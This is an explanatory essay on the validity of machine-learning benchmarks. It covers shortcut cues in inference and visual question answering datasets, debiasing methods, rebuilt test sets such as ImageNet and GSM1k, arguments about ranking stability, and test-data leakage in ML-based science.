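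The steepest fall in scores came on a test of argument comprehension. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that might link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Only one entrant in the original competition scored above 60%. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reported that BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for untrained people.

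They did not believe the result, so they looked for cues. The strongest was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one warrant contained it, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. Someone who followed that rule and guessed on the remaining items would score about 57%. BERT could combine many such cues, and when given only the warrants, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%.

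Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated (Google *is* a harmful monopoly), which made the formerly wrong warrant the right one. Every word in the warrants now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on the new test and never exceeded 53%. They concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The experiment supports that conclusion for models trained on the task's 1,210 original examples, but it does not show what BERT might have learned from better examples.

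According to Niven and Kao, the task's builders had already trained models on data mirrored in the same way, and these models did no better than chance on the original test. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) interprets a chance result of this sort as a sign that nobody could solve the task from words and phrases alone. After Niven and Kao's work, a more likely explanation is that mirroring had removed the cues and left those models with nothing they could learn.

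### Questions about photographs

Researchers in computer vision had found the same fault earlier in Visual Question Answering (VQA), a benchmark where a model answers questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, listed answers that a model could give without seeing the photograph. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Workers had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless the photograph showed one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

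Goyal and colleagues tried to make each question impossible to answer without its picture. They showed workers a question, its photograph and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. This worked for most questions, but for 22% the workers found no suitable photograph, sometimes because the answer rarely varies, as with the color of a banana.

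Models trained on the original VQA data scored lower on the balanced version. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a model that saw only the questions fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. When Goyal and colleagues retrained both on a balanced set as large as the original, the winner led the question-only model by 14.6 points, up from 12.2 on the original benchmark. Balancing had made the pictures matter somewhat more, but a model could still score over 40% without them.

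### Where researchers put the fault

Researchers accepted the SNLI result but disagreed about what it implied. Two groups who later criticised how others had interpreted it repeated the measurement with newer models, and both got about 70% accuracy from the hypotheses alone.

Most of the explanations blamed the data. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the problem to the distribution of examples, in which some kinds of contradiction or entailment are far too common, even though the artifacts do not make any single example wrong. McCoy and colleagues also considered the models' design but concluded that the training set was the larger cause. Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it was unlikely to have scored 0% on swapped sentences because it couldn't represent the difference. Training on MultiNLI had done little to make it use that distinction.

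They tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, and retraining the same models. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. The exception had no information about word order, so it could not have learned the difference. Blaming the dataset was therefore more than an excuse, because it led to a prediction that could have failed.

In Chinn and Brewer's terms, this response was a peripheral change. Researchers accepted the data, explained them and gave up part of what they had believed, that a high score on these particular datasets showed an ability to draw inferences. They still believed that training a model on enough examples and testing it on similar ones would reveal its ability, as long as the examples were good enough. Some made stronger claims about models. Niven and Kao told readers to discard BERT's 77% as meaningless, and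 Gururangan and colleagues said inference was still a hard open problem, but both papers ended by recommending a better test set.

The response also resembles what Lakatos called lemma incorporation, because Poliak and colleagues turned the failed assumption into a routine check. They proposed that anyone reporting a new inference model also report a version given only the hypotheses.

### How well the repairs worked

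Some dataset builders took up the proposal. *AmericasNLI* (2021), an inference dataset for languages with very little digital text, reports hypothesis-only scores. The best was 44.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing, so some artifacts had carried over from the older datasets it was based on. Nearly all the models scored higher with the premises than without them, which gave readers some reason to trust that improvement.

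Checking for artifacts is easier than collecting data without them. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several new sets of instructions for workers. Hypothesis-only models did worse on the resulting data than on data from the usual instructions, which suggests fewer artifacts, but the new examples may simply have been of lower quality. Carelessly written examples are harder to guess from the hypothesis alone, and they are also harder to learn from.

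Removing the easy examples afterwards can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues noted that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion can also remove real knowledge. "Animal" signals entailment partly because a dog is an animal, which a model ought to learn. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance cues across the labels, as Niven and Kao later did by mirroring their items.

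Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model that can use only the suspected cue. They then train the main model in a way that gives it little credit for examples the limited model already gets right. In the simplest version, each training example has the weight

1 − b,

where *b* is the probability that the limited model assigns to the correct answer. If the limited model is 95% sure that a hypothesis beginning with "Nobody" is a contradiction, and it is, that example counts for only 0.05. Another version multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so that the main model has to supply what the cue does not, and then drops the limited model at test time.

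*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reports that the weighting raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its MultiNLI score from 84.2% to 83.5%. The gain is smaller than it may look because half the HANS pairs are entailments, which an overlap rule gets right, so a model that uses only that rule scores 50%. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the method required knowing which cue to discount, in this case word overlap.

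*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoided having to name the cue by using a weak general model, assuming that a weak learner will pick up whatever is easiest. The main model improved significantly on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads and lost a little on MultiNLI. On a question-answering dataset, mixing in some ordinary training worked better than completely discounting the weak model's knowledge, probably because the weak model had learned some things worth keeping. Gururangan and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with "animal".

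McCoy and colleagues had tested whether their repair, the added training examples, carried over to new cases. They withheld some sentence types from the additions and then tested BERT on them. BERT did well on some, such as sentences that opened with "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow. The additions included many passives where the hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" to any passive. The training also helped on a separate set of comparisons between people and animals, greatly when the sentences were short and modestly when they were long.

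The worst outcome was in visual question answering. Balancing had reduced the old imbalances without removing them. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) notes that "2" was still the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the balanced training set. Other researchers had re-divided the same data into a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". For each type of question, the common answers differ between the training and test sets, so a model that memorises common answers should fail.

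Many teams designed methods for VQA-CP, and scores rose steadily. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) found that most of these methods exploited how the benchmark split its data. An answer's frequency in the test set was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency in training, so a method could score higher simply by avoiding answers that were common in training. Many teams had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models, which made it easy to find this trick by accident. And they had usually checked performance on ordinary questions only after retraining on the balanced data, where the trick had less effect and so went unnoticed.

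To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods. One ignored the photograph, looked at the first few words of a question, counted the answers to such questions in the training set, and picked an answer at random, with rarer answers more likely to be chosen. Methods this crude beat the best published results on some types of question. This line of repair was degenerating by Lakatos's standard, since many of the proposed fixes were fitted to one known test and would have failed, or needed considerable rework, if the bias had come from another source.

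### What a partial-input score can prove

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned that a dataset can pass the new hypothesis-only check and still be full of artifacts. To show this, they made a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and each premise is replaced with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can read the answer from it.

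A premise-only model would expose that trick, so they also made a version with one code word in each sentence, where only the pair of words identifies the label. For instance, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, while A with F and C with B both mean contradiction.

Real data have milder cases of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its SNLI score rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had got wrong before. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people in photographs tend to smile at cameras. The overlap rules that HANS tests are a larger example. They depend on both sentences, so no partial-input baseline could have found them.

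A similar gap weakened attempts to build harder datasets. SWAG, a benchmark about choosing the next event in a story, used wrong answers selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, which saw the full input, solved it easily. Feng and colleagues concluded that such filtering may make a dataset only hard enough to fool the classifiers used as filters.

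The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because it could. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to learn the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may still learn the task.

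Srikanth and Rudinger took 600 items that a simple model had got right, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset, and edited the context of each so that the correct label changed. In one, a hypothesis about a girl riding her ox in a desert contradicted a premise set in a green field. They moved the premise to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. After such edits, the giveaway words in the hypothesis point to the wrong answer. Researchers call a collection of these small, answer-changing edits a contrast set, which is the kind of test suggested earlier for the invented benchmark.

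RoBERTa, a standard model, correctly labeled between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI items for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the neutral items edited into entailments. A simpler model given the same text without word order got 16% overall, so the edits had not introduced obvious new cues. This is good evidence that RoBERTa often used the premise. It also shows that the original SNLI scores were less hollow than a 70% hypothesis-only result had suggested.

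The result does not extend to every dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the edits with an automatic test that they could run on ten datasets. They took items that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated item. The right answer is then almost always neutral, so a model that keeps its old answer has probably ignored the premise. Whether models did so depended mainly on the dataset. When they gave GPT-3, an early large language model, more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it became less attentive to the replaced text.

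Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose looking inside the model instead. They trained two small models to write database queries, one of them without the description of the database's table and columns, so it had to memorise which names to use. It still got 93.5% of the table and column names right. They then altered a column name and checked whether this changed each model's preferred answer through the same internal layer each time. The memorising model passed in 59% of cases and the other in 76%. The check distinguished the two models, but counting fully correct queries did so at least as well, with 72% for the memorising model and 94% for the other.

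### Larger models and newer data

BERT had done less badly on HANS than older models, perhaps because it had already trained on so much text. Later language models have trained on far more, and users mostly give them few or no examples, so they have less opportunity to learn the patterns peculiar to one benchmark from its training set. They can still reproduce such patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used language models instead of human workers to write hypotheses. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently revealed the answers in much the same way as the human workers' did, and more consistently.

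The most recent measurement on leading models comes from CLadder, a different test of reasoning that uses templates to generate yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which factors influence which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether doing one thing makes another more likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that some types of question can nearly always be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A simple classifier using only surface features of the text reached 87%. An earlier study had ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts, so this is another case of a check that missed cues.

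Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions. Deleting the description of what influences what, which a formal solution requires, lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they also deleted the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers think the models most likely picked up CLadder's patterns from copies of its data on the internet.

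Srikanth and Rudinger's objection applies here too. A person who could do the full calculation might also guess well from an incomplete question, so these deletions show that a model can answer well without the information, not that it ignores the information when present. Clarke and colleagues also report results on CounterBench, an independent benchmark with similar questions, that are harder to interpret. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, while the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. If the language models had learned the same surface features as the classifier, they should have done well on CounterBench too. They may have learned patterns peculiar to CLadder, or CounterBench may be flawed.

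Partial-input problems also persist in datasets that people use for practical purposes. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. Researchers regularly report F1 scores above 0.98 on it. F1 combines the share of fakes that a model catches with the share of flagged articles that are fake, and its maximum is 1. Verma gave a classifier only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", and it scored exactly 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no subject labels.

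The dataset had other leaks. The news agency Reuters was named in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the articles in an ordinary test set also appeared word for word in the training set. Yet when Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the score of a simple text classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well lowered it to 0.926. The real articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from other publishers, so almost any feature of house style tells them apart.

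Verma then tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Given one false and one true statement, the models ranked the false one as more suspicious 54% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. All of them were less accurate than a rule that called every statement true. Verma acknowledges that some of the drop may be due to the change from full articles to single sentences.

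DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT but still larger than the simple classifiers, did better than they did on the original test but much worse when the training and test articles had different subject labels. Its F1 on the second test was 0.26, although it had scored 0.9995 on the held-out articles used to choose the best version of the model. Verma recommends that anyone who uses the collection also report the score from the subject labels alone, much as Poliak and colleagues had recommended for inference in 2018. The audit of the simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on one computer.

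## Fresh test sets: lower scores, stable rankings

The researchers who found annotation artifacts mostly blamed particular datasets. Others stopped defending the scores and argued that a benchmark can mismeasure every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. Chinn and Brewer would call this response reinterpretation. It is the strongest defence of benchmarking, mainly because researchers have tested it by writing new test questions and scoring old models on them.

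### Rebuilding two famous tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models for almost ten years against the same pictures in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. If repeated testing had inflated the scores, models should do worse on new pictures of the same kind, and the latest models should lose the most because they came after the most rounds of tuning.

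Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates for a category and asked them to select every picture that belonged to it. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose ten new pictures per category with a spread of selection frequencies that matched the originals. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students labelled the new pictures, as students had done for the original.

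They then scored existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures. Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
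| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

With five guesses per picture, the best ImageNet model scored 96% on the original test set but 90% on a new one, a score between the winning results of 2013 and 2014. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Chance could not explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most one point.

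Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning on the old test inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new pictures. One model's scores cannot separate these two gaps, but the scores of many models give a strong hint. Plotted against each other, the old and new scores fell close to a straight line:

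ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

Each point that researchers had gained on the old ImageNet test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. If the later gains had come from tuning models to the old test's particular pictures, each point would have been worth less than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that a decade of reusing the old test had done little damage. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

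The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same Flickr candidates to show how sensitive scores were to the choice of pictures. All the pictures were correctly labelled. The version with the pictures that workers selected most often had an average selection frequency of 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower on a middle version, at 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the matched version, at 73%. This 14-point spread was about as large as the range of scores among all the tested neural networks that clearly beat AlexNet, the 2012 winner.

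They also offered a simple mathematical model in which scores fall and the order holds. Each neural network has a single level of skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The network's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A harder test raises μ for every network alike, so all the scores fall, but a network with more skill always scores higher than one with less. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It does show which assumption protects the ranking, namely that one kind of skill decides every picture. If networks had different strengths, a new test could favour some of them and change the order.

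This kind of experiment can reveal damage from reuse, and sometimes from leakage, but it is a poor test for artifacts. If new workers wrote hypotheses for SNLI under the original instructions, they would probably again write that someone was asleep, and a model that relied on that cue would do well on the new test too.

### How much of the drop came from the new pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching of selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues had measured each picture's frequency with about ten workers, so the estimates were rough. Suppose a picture from ImageNet and a picture from a Flickr search both have an estimated frequency of 75%. ImageNet's builders had already discarded most doubtful pictures, so the ImageNet picture's true frequency is probably higher than 75%.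 Most of the Flickr candidates were worse, so the Flickr picture's true frequency is probably lower. Treating such pairs as equal repeatedly put slightly worse pictures in the new test set.

Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times, and only more flips could distinguish it from a trick coin.

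Their simplest model gives the size of the error. With *n* workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test has the intended spread of frequencies, and the rest keeps the spread of the Flickr candidates, which α and β describe. With ten workers and the illustrative values α = β = 2, about 29% of the new test is in effect unmatched. More workers reduce the error, but no finite number removes it.

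Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference between the two sets, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

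The dispute illustrates Collins's experimenter's regress. The lower scores count against the models only if the new pictures are as easy as the old ones. Researchers could not use the models' scores to check this, because the dispute was about what those scores meant. Recht and colleagues used human judgements to measure difficulty independently, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that this measure was biased. Engstrom and colleagues' own measurement could also be challenged, because they had paid workers more and screened them, and these workers selected the same ImageNet pictures far more often than the earlier workers had.

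They answered that challenge by going back to the raw data from the first experiment and repeating the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts, and a difference in workers could not account for the increase. An ordinary check had settled much of the dispute without proving either test perfect, which fits Franklin's reply to Collins. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, a real difference between the pictures, or further bias. Such bias could arise, for example, because two groups of workers, years apart, had by then approved the ImageNet pictures, while only one group had approved the new ones.

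Neither side's result cast doubt on the ranking. After the correction, the old and new scores still fell along a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09. This removes the evidence that scores improved faster on new pictures than on old ones, but there is still no sign that the gains were fading.

### Random splits and a deliberately different dataset

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching a new test set to an old one. The site normally splits each test set at random between the public ranking and the final one, so neither part should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a 2019 study that shares several authors with the ImageNet experiment, compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. Even the best entries' public scores were typically inflated by less than one percentage point, if at all. Most of the exceptions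 had an obvious cause, such as a test set of a few hundred items or a non-random split. The organisers of a competition on decoding brain recordings, for instance, had split the data by person.

The study deliberately leaves out changes of rank, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that rankings are stable. When hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, random noise can reorder them even if no score changes much. The study does support Recht and colleagues' view that repeated testing had done little harm. It also shows that absolute scores can carry over well to new questions if they are a random sample from the same collection.

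In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but it uses none of ImageNet's categories, which include 147 kinds of dog. A program chose the pictures from a huge collection taken from the web, using only the similarity between a picture's caption and the category's definition, and no person checked the labels.

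They then trained six network designs from scratch on ImageNot. All six had been milestones on ImageNet, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. The best scored about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both. Each later design also improved on AlexNet by a similar amount on both datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect, so they could have kept adjusting a disappointing model until it reached its usual place. To prevent this, they decided in advance which settings they could adjust and gave each design the same number of training runs. Six designs can be ranked in 720 different orders, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. But most of the designs were far apart in quality, which made the ranking easier to reproduce than that number suggests. On CIFAR-10, the two best designs swapped places, but the difference between them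 was within the margin of error.

The experiment compared methods of building a model, with each design learning the new categories from the same new pictures, so it does not show that finished models keep their order wherever people use them. The revised abstract of *ImageNot*, from December 2025, claims identical rankings only for designs trained from scratch, whereas the first version also included models that started from earlier training. Shirali and Hardt tested finished models in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They collected web pictures for ImageNet's own categories, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. They attribute this to ImageNet's builders choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured simple and stereotypical examples. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models' order stayed stable there too.

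### School arithmetic

Researchers had a new reason to write fresh questions for language models, because the old ones might be in the training data. OpenAI released GSM8k, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, in 2021. By June 2024, the best models were getting over 95% of them right.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8k. In one problem, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the price per share that would earn him $24. (The answer is $44.) The writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples, and each wrote problems that needed a set number of steps. They used no language models, and other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205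 remained after these checks and a final selection that made the answers similar in size to those in GSM8k.

The dispute over ImageNet was about difficulty, so it matters whether the new problems were harder than the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were no harder. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

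The drops on the new problems varied widely, with the largest around 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse.

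A model with an inflated score could still have real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's questions word for word tended to lose more points, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models had escaped the drop in scores. Developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions beforehand made no difference. The researchers leaned towards the second reason because Mistral's largest model showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

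Uneven drops in score can change a ranking. Two models with the same GSM8k score could be 8 points apart on new problems. The order is most likely to change between models from different developers, whereas two Phi models of different sizes may well keep their order because both scores drop.

### Hardt's argument from rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist in Tübingen who co-wrote the Kaggle study and *ImageNot*, uses these results to defend benchmarks in general. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians said to keep the test set locked away, but researchers put it on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. He explains this with three premises.

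The first premise is that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. The ImageNet experiments support this, but they don't show that scores never carry over. Scores did carry over on Kaggle, and much of the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test came from a subtle error in selecting its images. Scores are still hard to rely on, because an expert team following the original procedure made that error without noticing.

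The second premise is that rankings largely do carry over. The evidence is good for image classifiers, including on *ImageNot*, where the prediction could have failed. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the order is mostly the same whether a model gets one guess or five, although finer comparisons depend on the metric. The evidence is weakest at the top of the leaderboard. The first and fourth models on the old ImageNet test both scored 72.2% on the new one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared old scores with scores on corrected labels and found that the two were closely related among weaker models but less so among stronger ones. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's official labels did, so the official labels could no longer reliably show which of these models was better. A fresh test is most likely to change which model ranks first, the position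 that machine learning rewards most.

The third premise is that a research field needs rankings more than true scores. A researcher choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, even if the true score of each is unknown. Salaudeen and Hardt imagine two copies of one benchmark with different shares of random labels. Models would get different scores on the two copies, but the copies would measure the same thing. They infer that a benchmark may not need clean labels if the errors are unbiased. Such errors still make small differences between models harder to detect.

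The table illustrates the argument with four invented models. The scores in the second and third columns come from Recht and colleagues' formula, with skills of 2.1, 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8, a variance of 1.25, and a mean difficulty that rises from 0 on the old test to 0.5 on the fresh one. The last column differs only in assuming that Model B had trained on some of the old questions.

| Model | Old test | Fresh test | Fresh test if B's old score came partly from leakage |
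|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| B | 88% | 81% | 66% |
| C | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 58% | 58% |

On the ordinary fresh test, every score falls by between 6 and 12 points, but the order remains A, B, C, D. A researcher who had used the old test to choose between designs would therefore have chosen correctly every time. The old scores were still poor estimates of accuracy on the fresh questions. A newspaper that wanted 90% accuracy would have bought Model A because it scored 92% on the old test, and got 86%. In the last column, B falls behind C, which no one could have predicted from the old scores.

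Even a stable ranking doesn't show how the models get their answers. If every image classifier relied mostly on texture, the one that detected texture best might rank first on one set of photographs after another. Hardt's argument therefore supports only the last of the three claims people base on scores, that raising them is progress. It supports that claim only if the thing that improves is worth improving.

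The ranking may also change when people are included. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for models as on the old ones. A model that narrowly outscored people on the old test could score below them on the new one, even if its rank among models stayed the same.

### Where rankings fail

Hardt raises two of the main objections. In the ImageNet years, competitors normally trained their models on the same pictures. Language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model's training data may contain far more material resembling the test than another's. The Max Planck essay compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. Memorising the actual questions is the extreme case, but a developer can also train a model on thousands of similar exercises without including any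 test question. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that this isn't cheating but still distorts comparisons between model families.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This restores the condition that held for ImageNet and resembles Lakatos's lemma incorporation. But it requires a way to train each competitor's model, and the resulting ranking may differ from that of the models in the form people use.

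His other objection concerns benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so their averages are 1.4 and 1.6 and A leads. Then someone enters a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A wins and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8, B's is still 1.6, and B now leads, although neither model has changed. Voting theorists have long studied this problem and know of no perfect solution. According to Hardt, the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes like this one. He concludes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks used for language models.

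The remaining objection is that many people need to know how well a system performs, not just how it ranks. Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, calls a benchmark a compass when it shows researchers which direction is better, and a certificate when it shows that a system is good enough to use. In interviews he cites, practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks were suitable for tracking progress, while people working on products and policy often thought they were inadequate for substantive decisions.

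Koyejo argues that the two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Researchers who use a bad benchmark as a compass waste some of their own training runs. When a bad certificate lets an unready system through, it usually harms users who had no part in the testing. A company can protect itself by running a pilot first, but a regulator often has to decide in advance on public evidence, and developers will aim for whatever threshold the regulator sets. A regulator also needs more than a ranking, because the safer of two models may still not be safe enough.

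He also thinks defenders have concluded too much from the ImageNet result, which shows that a ranking *can* survive a harder test of the same task. Researchers still have to establish for each benchmark whether the ranking survives leakage, saturation or unequal preparation.

Hardt does not dispute much of this. According to the abstract of his 2025 book, on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, scores can give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with him, introduces him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

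In his essay, Hardt also warns of a threat to the existence of benchmarking. As models overtake the people who write and mark the tests, researchers run out of ways to grade them. Other models could do the grading, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a small number of human-checked answers. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, he writes, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

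## Leaked test data and how the field came to live with it

Machine learning textbooks treat testing on training data as an error that invalidates the result. A researcher who finds test examples in the training set is supposed to remove them, train again and report the new score. Critics of machine learning in other sciences still apply this rule. Developers of large language models have gradually replaced it with a weaker one. They look for leaked questions, estimate how much the leak affected the score, and usually report the score anyway.

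### Where leakage still voids a result

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers by researchers who had looked for errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. The papers found leakage in all 17 fields they covered, affecting 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read the studies without checking the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. One review in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers.

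Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" in the broad sense and divide it into eight types in three groups. Researchers may fail to separate the training and test data, for example by leaving duplicates in both. They may give the model information it would not have in practice, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Or the test set may not represent the cases the claim is about. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

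Kapoor and Narayanan examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, but several papers reported that newer, more complex models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that had used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four had leaks, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had given its models stand-ins for the outcome.

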